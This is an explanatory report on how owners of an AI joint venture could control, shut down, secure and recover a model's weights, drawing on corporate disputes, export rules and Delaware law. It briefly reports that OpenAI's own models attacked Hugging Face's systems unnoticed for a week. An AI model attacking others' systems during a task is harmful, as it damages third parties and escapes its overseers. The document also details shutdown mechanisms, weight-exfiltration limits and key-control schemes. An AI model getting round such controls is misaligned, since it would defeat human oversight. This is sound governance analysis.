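Engineers can switch off a model in far less time than any of these disputes lasted. OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

| Event | Time |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's system stops a job's output after a halt order | 35 seconds at most |
| GR Burgr: from the motion to the dissolution order | 8 months |
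| *Haley v. Talcott*: from the first lawsuit to the dissolution order | More than a year |
| TransPerfect: from the petition to a third director who could break ties | 15 months |
| Arm China: from the vote against Wu to new management | 22 months |
| Danone and Wahaha: from the public accusation to the settlement | 29 months |
| TransPerfect: from the petition to the final ruling on the sale | 47 months |

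The 35 seconds cover only the last step, after someone has noticed the danger and someone with authority has given the order. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were attacking Hugging Face, so a faster shutdown would have made little difference then. Its system works on OpenAI's own computing jobs, and nothing suggests that it could stop a copy on a joint venture's servers. OpenAI's safety committee also has no authority over a partner that refuses to stop its copy.

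How much a delay matters depends on the danger. AI agents that are breaking into other companies' computers can do serious damage within minutes. A fault that occasionally produces a dangerous answer causes harm more slowly, but the harm adds up. Suppose the venture's model answers a million questions a day and gives dangerous help in one answer out of 100,000, or ten a day. If the owners took eight months to end their deadlock, as in the GR Burgr case, users would receive about 2,500 dangerous answers. A filter could reduce that number in the meantime, but owners who disagree about whether there is a danger may not agree on a filter either.

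The comparison is somewhat unfair to the courts. None of these disputes involved an urgent danger to the public, and TransPerfect took so long partly because Shawe contested almost everything. A judge who believed people might die would move much faster.

### Emergency court orders

A temporary restraining order is the fastest remedy a court can offer. The Court of Chancery can issue one within days, and occasionally within hours, before hearing the whole case. The owner requesting it must have a plausible legal claim, and must show that it will suffer irreparable harm without the order and that granting the order would do less harm than refusing it.

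The legal claim may be the hardest part of getting an emergency order for a developer that assigned its model without reserving any rights. The partner's directors may lawfully vote against a shutdown if they do so honestly, and a danger to the public does not by itself give the developer a right to shut down a model that the venture owns. The developer might argue that those directors knowingly ignored a danger, but bad faith is difficult to prove in a few days. It has a much stronger case for an emergency order if the owners' agreement already gives it a right to suspend the model and the partner is ignoring that right.

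A temporary court order can also work against safety. Such orders usually preserve the existing situation until the court can hear the case, and here the model is already running. If the developer hosts the model and announces a shutdown, the partner could ask the court to forbid it. The partner can point to lost customers and a contract that promises continuous service, which a judge can assess more easily than the results of a safety test. The developer may have to persuade the judge within a day or two that its engineers are right.

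A court can rule quickly on an urgent request for a receiver or custodian and still deny it if the case is weak. In December 2022, a shareholder in the payments company MovoCash asked the Delaware Court of Chancery to appoint a temporary one. In *Bighorn Ventures Nevada, LLC v. Solis et al* (2022), the judge ruled quickly because of the claimed urgency and the coming holidays, but denied the request, writing that it was "not a close call". According to the law firm Morris James' *Chancery Denies Motion Seeking Appointment of a Receiver*, the request failed the ordinary test for a custodian in section 226.

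Danone had mixed results with emergency requests. In November 2007 it obtained a freeze on the assets of offshore companies linked to Wahaha, according to DairyReporter's *Court rules against Danone in Wahaha battle* (2007). But China Economic Review's *Tribunal rejects Danone request against Wahaha* reports that an arbitration tribunal in Stockholm refused to stop Wahaha from expanding its competing business while the case continued. The refused order is more like a shutdown than the asset freeze is, since it would have restricted a business that was already operating.

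A developer might have a better chance in court if it asks for less than a full shutdown. A judge who will not take a $200 million-a-year business offline might still order the venture to block questions about biology, or to stop accepting new customers, until an expert has tested the model. The court can enforce any order only against people and companies within its jurisdiction, so it can fine a partner in Delaware for contempt but cannot itself shut down a model running on a server in another country.

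### A safety halt as commercial pressure

If one owner can stop the model alone, it may do so for money. In the example, the model earns the venture $200 million a year, so a one-month halt costs about $16.7 million, or $8.3 million for each owner. Suppose the developer sells a similar model through its own service, and 60% of the lost earnings move there. The developer gains $10 million and ends up about $1.7 million ahead, while the partner loses $8.3 million. An owner with a half share profits from a halt whenever its own business gains more than half of what the venture loses. Threatening a halt can be worth more than carrying it out, because the partner might accept a higher licence fee to avoid it.

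A rule that requires the partner's consent to stop the model gives the partner similar power. If the developer fears that an accident would damage its name, the partner can demand a larger share of the profits in return for its vote. At TransPerfect, each owner used its power to refuse what the other needed. A different rule would change which owner can make demands, but the owners could still bargain over safety.

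Courts offer some protection against an invented dispute. New York Business Divorce's *Contrived LLC Deadlock Doesn't Cut the Delaware Dissolution Mustard* (2022) describes a case where the Court of Chancery refused to dissolve a company because the deadlock was contrived. An owner that shut down the model on a pretext might therefore fail to force the venture's dissolution and might owe damages, but the other owner's customers would have left by the time the court ruled.

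A partner can test the developer's safety claim by looking at what the developer does with its own copy of the model. If the developer says a fault is too dangerous for the venture's customers but keeps selling the same version to its own customers, it probably has a commercial motive. This test does not work if the venture's fine-tuning caused the fault, because the developer's version may then be safe.

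## Who secures the weights and whether they can be recovered

An order to shut down a model works only if the people with access to its files carry it out. At Arm China, a dismissed chief executive stayed in charge for almost two years, partly because he held the company seal. A sceptic could conclude that whoever has the files, the hardware and the staff controls the model, and that the contract mostly determines who can sue afterwards.

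### The argument from possession

Dario Amodei made the technical part of this argument in July 2026, during a dispute over open-weight models. In a post published by Anthropic, he wrote that it is very difficult to apply guardrails to such models or monitor their use, and that once weights are released "they cannot be withdrawn". He has also argued that developers cannot update weights after release, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* agrees, and adds that nobody can limit how fast a model answers on someone else's hardware. The technical point holds even though Anthropic sells closed models and so gains if customers distrust open ones.

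Delivering weights to one partner is less drastic than publishing them, because the developer can sue a known company. The weights also stay secret, so trade secret law still protects them. And a partner with $600 million in the venture has a lot to lose from a serious breach. But if the partner breaches the agreement anyway, the developer has no more technical control over the delivered copy than over a published one.

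Holding the weights also has advantages for safety. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the logs of the attack by OpenAI's models, closed commercial models refused the task on security grounds, according to Axios, so it used open models it could run itself. A venture with its own copy could likewise keep working in an emergency if a hosted model were unavailable or unhelpful.

The sceptic is probably right about who decides what runs today. But over several years, the venture will also need chips, engineers and new versions, which the files do not provide. A developer that has handed over the weights may therefore still control the model's future, unless its engineers go to work for the venture or its know-how leaks. RAND notes that some of this know-how can pass to an outsider in a brief conversation.

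### Why a second copy adds risk

RAND warned in 2024 that thieves can steal a company's weights if a less secure copy exists somewhere, even if the company's security is otherwise comprehensive.

Suppose that in any year thieves have a 2% chance of stealing the weights from the developer and a 10% chance of stealing them from the venture, and that the two risks are independent. The chance of losing at least one copy is

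1 − 0.98 × 0.90 = 11.8%.

If the developer spends heavily and halves its own risk, the total risk falls only to 10.9%, whereas it falls to 6.9% if the venture halves its risk. The developer would therefore do better to pay for the venture's security than to improve its own.

The venture may spend too little on security if left to itself, because it would count only its own losses from a theft. A theft would hurt the developer's whole business if the developer still sells the same model elsewhere. The two might also be unable to tell who was at fault, because their copies are identical. The developer could mark the venture's copy by changing a few unimportant weights, but a thief might erase the mark by fine-tuning the model.

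A second site also gives more people access to the weights. The programmer Salvatore Sanfilippo, who blogs as antirez, argues that a single insider with the wrong goals is enough to leak a closed model. Experts interviewed by RAND disagreed sharply about how many people should have access. Some thought the weights could not be secure unless the number fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. If the first group is right, two owners that each want their own engineers to work on the model would quickly reach the limit.

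RAND's stricter measures also include vetting investors and others in positions of influence. A joint venture partner is both an investor and a holder of the files, so the developer should examine the partner's owners and other business ties before delivering anything.

### From RAND's levels to the 2026 draft standard

RAND's 2024 report set out five security levels, which many people in the field still use. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, summarises level 1 as stopping amateurs, level 3 as dealing with organised cybercriminals and insiders, and level 5 as meant for a company that is a priority target of a state. Level 4 should stop most ordinary operations by leading state hacking groups. RAND called for four independent layers of security at level 4 and eight at level 5, and concluded that no company could yet reach level 5.

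The labs have since tightened their own rules. In May 2025 Anthropic announced protections that included limiting how fast data could leave the systems holding its weights and requiring two people to approve access to the weights. Labs publish few details of such measures, because a full description would help attackers.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft published in March 2026, sets out what labs would need to build now to reach security level 5 by 2028 or 2029. Contributors included security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI. The draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, a budget of up to $1 billion and several years to work. It would keep the most sensitive weights in "weight enclaves", isolated groups of computers, each within a single building, that run only tested and signed software. Critical operations would need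 two authorised people.

The draft would also put a physical limit on how much data can leave an enclave. This works because a model's weights are much larger than its answers. The 500-billion-parameter model in the earlier example takes up about 1 terabyte at two bytes per number. If the venture answers a million questions a day and each answer takes 2 kilobytes, its legitimate traffic is 2 gigabytes a day. A limit of 4 gigabytes a day would leave 2 gigabytes spare, and a thief who used all of it would need 500 days to copy the whole model. Copying a 25-gigabyte adapter would take less than two weeks, so the venture's own improvements are easier to steal than the full model. RAND's experts disagreed about this measure as well, and some thought it would be ineffective and would severely disrupt legitimate work.

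A joint venture would find these rules hard to follow. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help. If a government did the vetting, a foreign partner's engineers might fail solely because of their nationality. If a transfer of weights between two enclaves exceeded the limit, the weights would have to travel on encrypted disks, which is manageable for four updates a year but awkward for daily ones.

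The draft is a preliminary, non-binding proposal for the most dangerous models. A venture with an older or specialised model could reasonably use weaker security. But the developer should not deliver the weights to a site that is less secure than the developer considers necessary for its own sites.

### Ways to host and lock the weights

The owners can reduce the importance of possession by separating the files from the ability to use them.

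| Arrangement | What it prevents | What it cannot prevent |
|---|---|---|
| The developer hosts the model | The partner copying or changing the weights | The developer cutting off the service |
| A third party hosts it | Either owner taking or changing the files alone | Conflicting instructions, or an order from the host's government |
| Encrypted weights on approved chips | The partner reading the weights in its own data centre | Harmful use of the running model, or a skilled physical attack |
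| A key split between the owners | Either owner unlocking the model alone | Misuse by someone who has already seen the whole key |

Even when the developer hosts the model, the partner can train a new model on its answers, which is called distillation. In his post, Amodei calls for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation. The partner is unusually well placed to distill the model because it is a large, legitimate customer whose heavy use would not look suspicious.

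A third-party host can be more neutral, but it may also be a shareholder, as Oracle is in the American TikTok venture it hosts. Owners who distrust each other may prefer a host without shares. They need to tell the host in advance whose orders to obey. If one owner tells it to stop the model and the other tells it to continue, the host will probably do nothing until a court decides, and the model will keep running. Using a third-party host also adds its staff to the people who might leak the weights.

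Encryption allows the partner to run the model in its own building without being able to read it. Engineers call the method confidential computing, and it works in four steps:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip, which lets the chip prove its identity.
2. When the chip starts, it sends a signed report on the software that it is running.
3. A separate computer, the key server, checks the report and sends the key to the weights only if it recognises both the chip and the software.
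4. The chip decrypts the weights internally and encrypts them again before they leave it.

If the key expires every 24 hours and approved software obeys the expiry, whoever runs the key server can stop the model within a day by refusing to renew the key. This restores much of the control the developer would have under hosted access, along with the partner's fear of losing the model. If the key never expires, the partner has little to fear from the developer, but the developer cannot stop the model.

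The experts RAND interviewed overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the right next step, though it was not ready for commercial use in mid-2024. Thiergart and colleagues point out that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still rely on the server's main processor for some of their protection, and that chipmakers' security claims exclude physical attacks. A partner that owns the building has plenty of time to attempt one. Current systems also do not stop someone from extracting the weights by combining several permitted operations. Confidential computing will therefore probably deter an ordinary company, but a developer should not rely on it against a partner with a state's help.

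Splitting the key means that the developer does not have to hold it alone. In a simple version, the key is a secret number S. A computer picks a random number r and gives the developer S + r, the partner S + 2r and an independent supervisor S + 3r. If S is 42 and r is 7, the three shares are 49, 56 and 63. The developer and the supervisor can subtract their shares, halve the result to get 7, and take it from 49 to recover 42. Someone who has only the 49 learns nothing useful, because S could be any number. (Real systems do this arithmetic with enormous numbers that wrap round like the hours on a clock.)

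With this two-out-of-three split, either owner can start the model with the supervisor's help, but the supervisor cannot start it alone. If only the two owners hold shares and both shares are required, each owner can block the next renewal, so a disagreement eventually stops the model. However, an owner can then disable the venture's main asset by losing its share or by refusing to use it during a dispute over money.

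Splitting the key fails if someone reassembles it on an ordinary computer, because anyone who controls that computer can copy the key or the unlocked weights. The owners must instead combine the pieces of the key inside an approved chip. They must also decide who can approve new software, since a partner that can approve its own programs could approve one that copies the weights out. Both owners' engineers will probably ask for exceptions when they want to fine-tune or debug the model, and each exception weakens the system.

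### AMD's venture in China

A venture between AMD, an American chip designer, and a Chinese partner is one of the best tests of the possession argument, because the partner carried on after losing AMD's support. In 2016 AMD formed two companies with the partner, then known as THATIC and now as Hygon. AMD licensed the companies technology based on its Zen processor design for $293 million plus royalties.

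The structure was meant to keep the most sensitive rights under AMD's ownership. The chips use x86, an instruction set that AMD shares with Intel under a cross-licence. According to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Will Add AMD's China Joint Venture to Entity List*, AMD owned 51% of one company, HMC, and 30% of the other, which designed the chips. PC Gamer's *China starts building x86 processors based on AMD's Zen architecture* describes how HMC licensed the technology to the design company, which designed a chip and sold the design back. HMC then had a factory make the chips and passed them to the design company, which sold them to customers.

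AMD also held some knowledge back. Tom's Hardware initially reported that AMD had given the venture the register transfer level code, which is roughly the source code of a processor. *AMD Not Conducting Further Technology Transfers of x86 IP to China JV* (Tom's Hardware, 2019) reports that AMD denied this and said the venture could modify some parts of the design for the Chinese market. AMD's general counsel later said the company had put in place significant protections against reverse engineering for future processors, and that the US Commerce Department had told AMD before the deal that the technology was not restricted.

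The government's position changed three years later, on 24 June 2019, when the department put Hygon and both ventures on the Entity List, which names organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. Thompson Hine's *U.S. Government Adds Five Chinese Entities to Entity List* (2019) explains that the licence requirement covered every item subject to the export rules, and that the department would presume against granting one. AMD said it had taken steps to ensure that no more technology went to listed companies. It had already decided not to license newer designs to the venture.

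By then AMD had little financial leverage. It had recorded $286 million in licence income by March 2019, almost all of the agreed fee, according to the yearly figures in Tom's Hardware's *AMD Fires Back at China Chip Accusations in Strongly Worded Statement*.

Hygon kept using the technology it had licensed from AMD. In its August 2022 listing notice, Hygon said that AMD had stopped providing technical services and that it had developed its later products alone. It also said that it had complied with the licence and that nothing had yet prevented it from using the licensed technology. By the end of 2021 it was selling three product lines, and its annual revenue had risen from about 380 million yuan in 2019 to 2.3 billion.

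Hygon (海光信息, 2026) reported that its revenue grew 57% in 2025 to 14.4 billion yuan, and that it had 2,766 research and development staff and was developing several new processors. It also said that it designs its own microcode, the low-level instructions inside a processor that engineers can change to repair some security flaws. This closely parallels a joint venture learning to write its own safety updates for an AI model.

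AMD owned 51% of HMC but got less from it than that share suggests. AMD did not treat HMC as a subsidiary in its accounts, and Hygon's 2025 report lists both HMC and the design company as Hygon's subsidiaries. HMC made a net profit of only 28 million yuan that year, while the design company made about 3.7 billion. The arrangement met the owners' licensing needs, but Hygon's side had the business and most of its engineers.

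The American restrictions did slow Hygon down. heise's *Hygon C86-5G* reports on a leaked plan for a 128-core processor that is probably still based on Zen. If the plan is accurate, two redesigns have raised the work done per clock cycle by 15% and then 17%, about 35% in total. That would match AMD's Zen 3, two generations behind the Zen 5 design AMD has sold since 2024. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC is not allowed to supply Hygon, so Hygon has to find another factory. Hygon warns in its annual report that it could also lose suppliers of design software and components.

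Hygon's sales figures overstate its technical independence, because demand for AI computing was booming and Chinese customers had strong reasons to buy domestic chips. One related customer accounted for 57% of its 2025 sales. Even so, the case supports the possession argument. AMD had withheld technology, kept a majority of one venture and stopped all support, but its partner still built a large business on the original licence.

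A venture that has a model's weights should find it easier to keep using its current version than Hygon did, since running a model requires no factory. Keeping up could be harder, because models become outdated faster than processors. The Entity List stopped AMD from helping Hygon but didn't stop Hygon from using the technology. If a government did the same to an AI venture, the model would stay in service, but the developer could not legally fix safety problems in it.

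### Getting the weights back

When a joint venture ends, it can return a model file and still keep a copy, whereas an owner that gets its machines back can check that they have all arrived. The developer therefore needs the venture to have a duty to delete the model, and that duty should cover more than the original file. Fine-tuned versions contain most of the developer's work, and backups and unfinished training runs may too. A smaller model trained on the original's answers has much of its ability, even though it contains none of its weights.

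The partner may reasonably object to deleting a fine-tuned version of the model, because it also contains what the model learned from the partner's data, and the partner may have paid for the training. Storing the fine-tuning as an adapter in a separate file would let the partner keep the adapter and delete the developer's weights.

Nobody can fully prove that every copy of the weights has been deleted. A director can sign a certificate, and an auditor can compare the venture's servers with its logs, but neither will find a disk that someone took home. The most reliable method is to keep the weights encrypted from the start and then destroy the key, which makes every encrypted copy useless at once, including forgotten backups. This works only if nobody ever copied the key or the decrypted weights.

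Some developers promise at the outset never to ask for their technology back. AMD did this in another Chinese deal in 2016, when it sold 85% of two chip-packaging factories to Tongfu Microelectronics for about $371 million. *The Chip Packaging IP That Export Controls Cannot Reach* (Wilcox, 2026) quotes Tongfu's description of the technology licence as free, permanent and irrevocable. The ventures may use the technology only at the factories in Suzhou and Penang, but they may use it for any customer. The licence continues even if AMD sells its remaining 15%.

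Chip packaging seemed routine in 2016 but has since become important for AI chips. The United States introduced controls on it in 2025, nine years after AMD transferred the technology. Wilcox found no public record that Tongfu had used AMD's technology for other customers, so the harm is possible but not established. But a developer could make the same mistake by granting a permanent licence for a model that looks harmless now. AMD and the ventures also depend on each other. AMD bought $1.5 billion of services from the ventures in the first nine months of 2025 and would struggle to replace them.

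### If an owner or the venture becomes insolvent

Insolvency can transfer the weights to someone neither owner chose. Under American law, the result depends on which party becomes insolvent and on whether the venture owns the model or only licenses it.

| Who becomes insolvent | The venture has a licence | The venture owns the weights |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | The venture can usually keep its existing rights, but not demand new versions | The venture keeps the weights and loses the developer's help |
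| The venture | The developer may be able to stop a transfer of the licence | The trustee can sell the weights to pay creditors |

When a company goes bankrupt, section 365 of the US Bankruptcy Code lets its trustee keep or reject contracts that both sides still have to perform. The trustee is the person who manages the bankrupt company's property, though in many reorganisations the company's own managers have the same powers. If a developer's trustee rejected the venture's licence, section 365(n) would let the venture keep using the model for the rest of the licence, provided it kept paying the agreed royalties. The Code's definition of intellectual property expressly includes trade secrets, so this right should cover secret weights even if copyright does not protect them.

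Section 365(n) preserves rights as they stood when the bankruptcy began. It does not make the trustee train new versions, send safety updates or keep servers running. A venture that relies on hosted access could therefore lose the model. It could protect itself with an escrow agreement, under which a third party holds a copy of the weights and releases it if the developer fails. If the weights are encrypted, the escrow has to include the key. Some countries, including Germany, have no equivalent of section 365(n) in their insolvency law.

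If the venture goes bankrupt, section 365(c) prevents its trustee from keeping or transferring a contract when other law would let the developer refuse to deal with a stranger. Courts generally treat non-exclusive patent and copyright licences this way, so the licensor can refuse a new licensee. In Delaware bankruptcies, the rule can also stop the venture itself from keeping the licence during a reorganisation, because courts there apply it whenever the venture could not transfer the licence to someone else, even if it has no plans to. Some courts in other states apply the rule only if the venture actually intends to transfer the licence.

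A developer cannot be sure of this protection for a model. If copyright does not cover weights, the protection may depend on state trade secret law, which is less settled. A clause that simply forbids transfer may not help, because section 365(f) overrides many such clauses.

If the venture owns the weights and goes bankrupt, they become part of the bankruptcy estate. A clause that returns them to the developer on insolvency will usually fail, because the Bankruptcy Code overrides terms that take property from a company for going bankrupt. To raise money for creditors, the trustee may sell the weights to the highest bidder, and a court can sometimes free the buyer from claims that others had on them. Bidders will want to test the model first, which creates another opportunity for a leak. The developer can also bid, though it may have to pay for a model it trained.

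Bankruptcy also triggers an automatic stay, which bars others from seizing the company's property or ending many of its contracts without the court's permission. A developer that tried to cut off a dangerous licensed model could violate the stay. The Bankruptcy Code makes an exception for governments enforcing police and regulatory powers, including public safety laws. A regulator may therefore be able to act when the developer has to wait for a judge, which supports the view that someone besides the owners needs authority over the model.

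### Government limits on moving weights

A government may forbid a developer from delivering the weights to a venture, or the venture from returning them. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued the first American export rule specifically for model weights, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. It required a licence to export unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, with exceptions for companies based in the United States and 18 allied countries.

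The rule would have covered the model in the earlier example, which was trained with 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. A venture based in Japan, one of the 18 allies, could probably have received the model without a licence, but one based in Albania could not have. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies were due to start complying with most of the rule, the department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. The department argued that the rule would have burdened companies and damaged relations with other countries.

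No general licensing rule for weights appears to have replaced it. American developers must still follow older restrictions, including the Entity List and bans on helping certain military and weapons programmes. Giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can also count as an export, so a venture in California might need a licence for its own foreign engineers. The department can also impose a requirement on one company by letter, as it did with Anthropic in June 2026.

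An executive order from earlier that month created another possible step before delivery. According to RUSI, the order invites developers to show certain new models to the government before any other trusted partner, and the threshold for which models count is classified. The preview is voluntary, but RUSI notes that the government can also compel what it requests, as its order to Anthropic shows. A developer planning to give its partner an unreleased model should allow time for the preview.

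China also restricts exports of some AI technology. In August 2020 it added personalised recommendation based on data analysis to its catalogue of restricted technologies, and this category appears to cover TikTok's algorithm. A company needs a licence to export restricted technology. China's export regulations cover transfers through investment and technical cooperation as well as trade, so a Chinese developer that contributed a restricted model to a foreign venture would need a licence even if it received only shares in return.

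If a venture in China receives an American model and fine-tunes it, the United States might stop the developer from sending fixes, and China might require a licence before the venture could send the improved weights back.

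## How far a contract can divide these powers in advance

The owners cannot lift an export ban by contract, but they can settle most other questions before the weights are transferred. The contract can let the venture own the model while giving someone else the power to shut it down, approve new versions or decide where to keep the files.

### Five clauses and who could abuse them

The simplest step is to lengthen the list of reserved matters. The developer could demand a right of consent before the venture releases a fine-tuned version, weakens the security of its servers or moves the weights to another company. But a developer that competes with the venture might withhold consent to a better version until the partner accepts a higher fee. The owners can limit this risk by agreeing on tests in advance and requiring the developer to consent within five days if the new version passes. A right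 of consent cannot stop a model that is already running unless the agreement requires consent for continued operation, for example after a written safety warning.

A special share has little or no financial value but gives its holder a veto under the company's charter. The holder can be the developer or an outside safety body. In a Delaware corporation, a class of shares gets its own vote on charter changes that would harm its special rights, so the two owners could not cancel a safety body's share without its consent, even if its vetoes were losing them money. The charter should extend this vote to mergers, since a merger could otherwise replace the charter without it. A safety body may use its veto too readily if it loses nothing when the model is off, and may be too lenient if it depends on the partner for its fees.

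A government can also hold a special share, though EU law limits how it may use one. In 2002 the EU's Court of Justice upheld Belgium's special shares in two energy companies. The minister could object only to specified decisions, within strict time limits, and for reasons a court could review. On the same day the court ruled against France's special share in the oil company Elf-Aquitaine, because the criteria for using it were too vague.

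The owners could instead add an independent safety director to the six they appoint. Delaware lets a corporation's charter give one director more or fewer votes than the others, so this director could break a tie on a shutdown and have no say on prices. But a director owes duties to the venture, and in an ordinary corporation cannot simply put the public ahead of the business. The owners could give the director more room to weigh the public interest by making the venture a public benefit corporation. Whoever pays or reappoints the safety director could pressure them, so one long term is safer than annual renewal. The director may also be unreachable when an emergency begins, and Delaware directors cannot vote by proxy.

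A step-in right lets someone take over the venture's operations for a limited time. Lenders use such rights in infrastructure projects when the company running the project fails. In an AI venture, the developer or an independent supervisor could take control of the servers after a safety warning, install a filter or stop the model, and hand back control within 72 hours. The right is of little use without a working administrator account or a share of the key to the weights. With that access, however, a developer could look through the partner's customer data or keep finding reasons to stay in control. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) warn in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* that foreign suppliers of closed models can restrict, degrade or end access to them. A foreign partner might fear that a developer would use a step-in right the same way. A log that both owners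 can read and a ban on removing files would help prevent misuse.

Buy-out clauses break a deadlock by ending the joint ownership. In a version called Russian roulette, one owner names a price for a half share, and the other must either sell its own half or buy the first owner's half at that price. This should produce a fair price, because the first owner does not know whether it will be buying or selling. The clause works badly when only one owner can keep the model up to date. Suppose the venture is worth $1.2 billion with the developer's support and $700 million without it, and the developer names a price of $400 million. If the partner buys, it pays $400 million for full ownership of a $700 million company, a net $300 million. If it sells, it gets $400 million, so it will sell, although its half was worth $600 million.

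The owners could remove much of this advantage by requiring the developer to supply new versions for two years after any sale. A partner with plenty of cash could also abuse the clause, by naming a low price when the developer cannot borrow. Either way, the process takes weeks, and the model keeps running in the meantime.

### Delaware corporations after *Moelis*

Under section 141(a) of Delaware's General Corporation Law, the board manages the business unless that law or the company's charter provides otherwise. A partner could therefore object that a safety veto in an ordinary contract takes decisions away from the directors.

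The Court of Chancery accepted a similar objection in February 2024. Ken Moelis had taken his investment bank public in 2014 with an agreement that required his approval for most major decisions. A pension fund bought shares that November and sued in March 2023, according to InvestmentNews' *Delaware court kills pension fund's nine-year challenge to Moelis & Company control* (2026). The court held that the approval rights were void under section 141(a). Moelis could lawfully have had much the same rights under the charter or a special share, so he lost largely because he had put them in a contract. Later that year the court reached a similar result for another company in *Seavitt v. N-Able, Inc* (2024).

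Delaware's legislature responded within months. *An Act To Amend Title 8 Of The Delaware Code* (2024), which the governor signed on 17 July, added section 122(18) to the General Corporation Law. Jenner & Block's *Validity of Stockholder Agreements with Delaware Corporations* lists three kinds of promise that a corporation can now make by contract: not to take specified actions, to get the consent of named persons or bodies before acting, and to ensure that it or others will act or refrain from acting. An AI venture could promise not to release an untested version, to get a safety body's consent before moving the weights, and to stop the model after a warning. It has to make these promises to a current or prospective shareholder, but the body whose consent it needs does not have to own shares, so the developer's contract could name an independent one.

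Even under the new section, a promise is unenforceable against the corporation if it conflicts with the charter or would break Delaware law even if it were in the charter (Richards, Layton & Finger, 2024). Directors also keep their duties when they decide whether the corporation will honour the contract. The partner's directors might decide that the venture would be better off breaking a promise to stop the model, and the developer would then have to ask a court to enforce the promise.

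On 20 January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the *Moelis* ruling because the pension fund had sued too late. O'Connell and Lagoumis (2026) explain that a corporate act is void only if the company had no lawful way to achieve the same thing. Moelis's company had one, so his rights were at most voidable, and a challenge to voidable rights can fail if it is brought too late. The court used a three-year limit as its guide, according to Mondaq's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Controversial Moelis Decision*. Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery's Ruling in Moelis* (2026) notes that the court did not decide whether the approval rights were valid or address the substance of section 122(18).

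A contractual safety veto is therefore more legally secure than it was in early 2024. A new contract can rely on section 122(18), and Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis* (2026) predicts that the appeal will make challenges harder in practice. Because the court did not settle the section's limits, cautious owners should also put the veto in the charter.

Owners can also choose a close corporation, a form of company with few shareholders. Delaware Code's *Agreements restricting discretion of directors* (2026) lets the holders of a majority of the votes restrict the board by written agreement. The shareholders who sign take on the directors' liability for the decisions they control. With two equal owners, both would have to sign, so a partner that gave the developer control over safety might share liability for the developer's mistakes.

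### What a Delaware limited liability company can and cannot agree

Owners have much more freedom in a Delaware limited liability company. The policy of the Limited Liability Company Act, stated in section 18-1101, is to give "maximum effect to the principle of freedom of contract". The owners do not need a board. Their agreement can let a safety body that owns no part of the company stop the model, and can require that body's consent to any amendment.

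The agreement can also make a prohibited act legally void. In *Holifield v. XRI Investment Holdings* (2023), the Delaware Supreme Court refused to recognise a transfer of an ownership interest because the company's agreement declared such transfers void, even though the company had gone along with it. An AI venture could use similar wording for any sale of the weights without the safety body's consent, but the buyer might copy them before a court ruled.

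The owners can remove their managers' fiduciary duties completely, but they cannot remove the implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing, or the liability for breaching it in bad faith. The covenant fills gaps in the contract and prevents some uses of a power that the owners would never have agreed to. Courts apply it sparingly and will not use it to rewrite a clear term, so a partner should not accept a clause that reads only that the developer "may stop the model". If the clause requires the developer to reasonably believe there is a serious danger, stopping the model to win a price negotiation would breach the clause itself.

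The agreement also cannot take away the rights of people who did not sign it. Injured users can still sue, and regulators can still act. Capital maintenance rules still protect creditors, and they can prevent a recall of the model but hardly ever a shutdown.

### Germany's two types of company

German law gives the owners of a GmbH considerable freedom to divide these powers, and the owners of a stock corporation much less. The managers of a GmbH must follow lawful instructions from its shareholders. Two equal shareholders might not agree on an instruction, but the company's articles can give one of them a personal right to issue safety instructions, which the other cannot remove without the holder's consent. But under section 37 of the GmbH Act, internal limits on a manager's authority have no effect on third parties. If a manager licensed the model to a customer without the required safety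 consent, the customer could usually rely on the contract.

In a German stock corporation, the management board runs the business on its own responsibility, and the articles can depart from the law only where the law expressly allows it. The supervisory board can require its consent for certain decisions. If it refuses, the management board can appeal to the shareholders, who can override it with three-quarters of the votes. Two equal owners could override the refusal whenever they agreed, so this veto would not protect the public against both of them.

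### The Volkswagen and Rivian venture

In November 2024 Volkswagen and Rivian, an American maker of electric vehicles, formed a Delaware limited liability company to develop software and electronics for their cars. The venture is one of the better-documented in technology because Rivian's securities filings describe it. Its legal structure resembles that of an AI venture fairly closely, because Rivian supplied existing technology that its partner wanted to use. The safety problem is less similar, since car software cannot help someone build a weapon.

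Rivian's *Form 8-K* (2024) describes a joint venture with Volkswagen in which each company owns 50%, appoints two of the four directors and names one of the two chief executives. Each also contributed $30 million in cash, along with some assets and staff. Volkswagen paid Rivian about $1.32 billion for its stake in the venture and a licence to Rivian's existing technology, and Rivian attributes $1.295 billion of what it received to the licence. Because Volkswagen paid Rivian directly for nearly all of the technology's value, the software's value as a capital contribution mattered little. An AI developer could use the same structure to keep ownership of its model.

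Rivian still gave up a good deal of control. Rivian's *Form 10-K* (2026) describes the licence as "perpetual, irrevocable, non-exclusive" and says that Volkswagen also received source code and trade secrets. The venture at first had access to an online repository of Rivian's code. Rivian then had to separate out the licensed part, deliver copies to the venture and Volkswagen, and close the repository to both. A later breach does not allow either side to undo the deal. A developer that licensed its weights on these terms could sue a partner that misused the model, but could not take back the licence.

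The filings are less clear about who owns new technology. Staff moving from Rivian had to sign agreements assigning their work to the venture and its affiliates. But Rivian says it has agreed to license certain technology that the venture will develop to Volkswagen, which suggests that Rivian has rights in at least some of it. The owners also planned a second equally owned company to license the technology to other carmakers.

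Under the main agreement, owners who disagree over its terms have 30 days to negotiate, and either can ask for a meeting of the chief executives. If that fails, three arbitrators decide the case under the rules of the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), with London as the legal seat. Appointing them can take 60 days, and they should try to finish the final hearing within six months after that, so the whole process could take about nine months.

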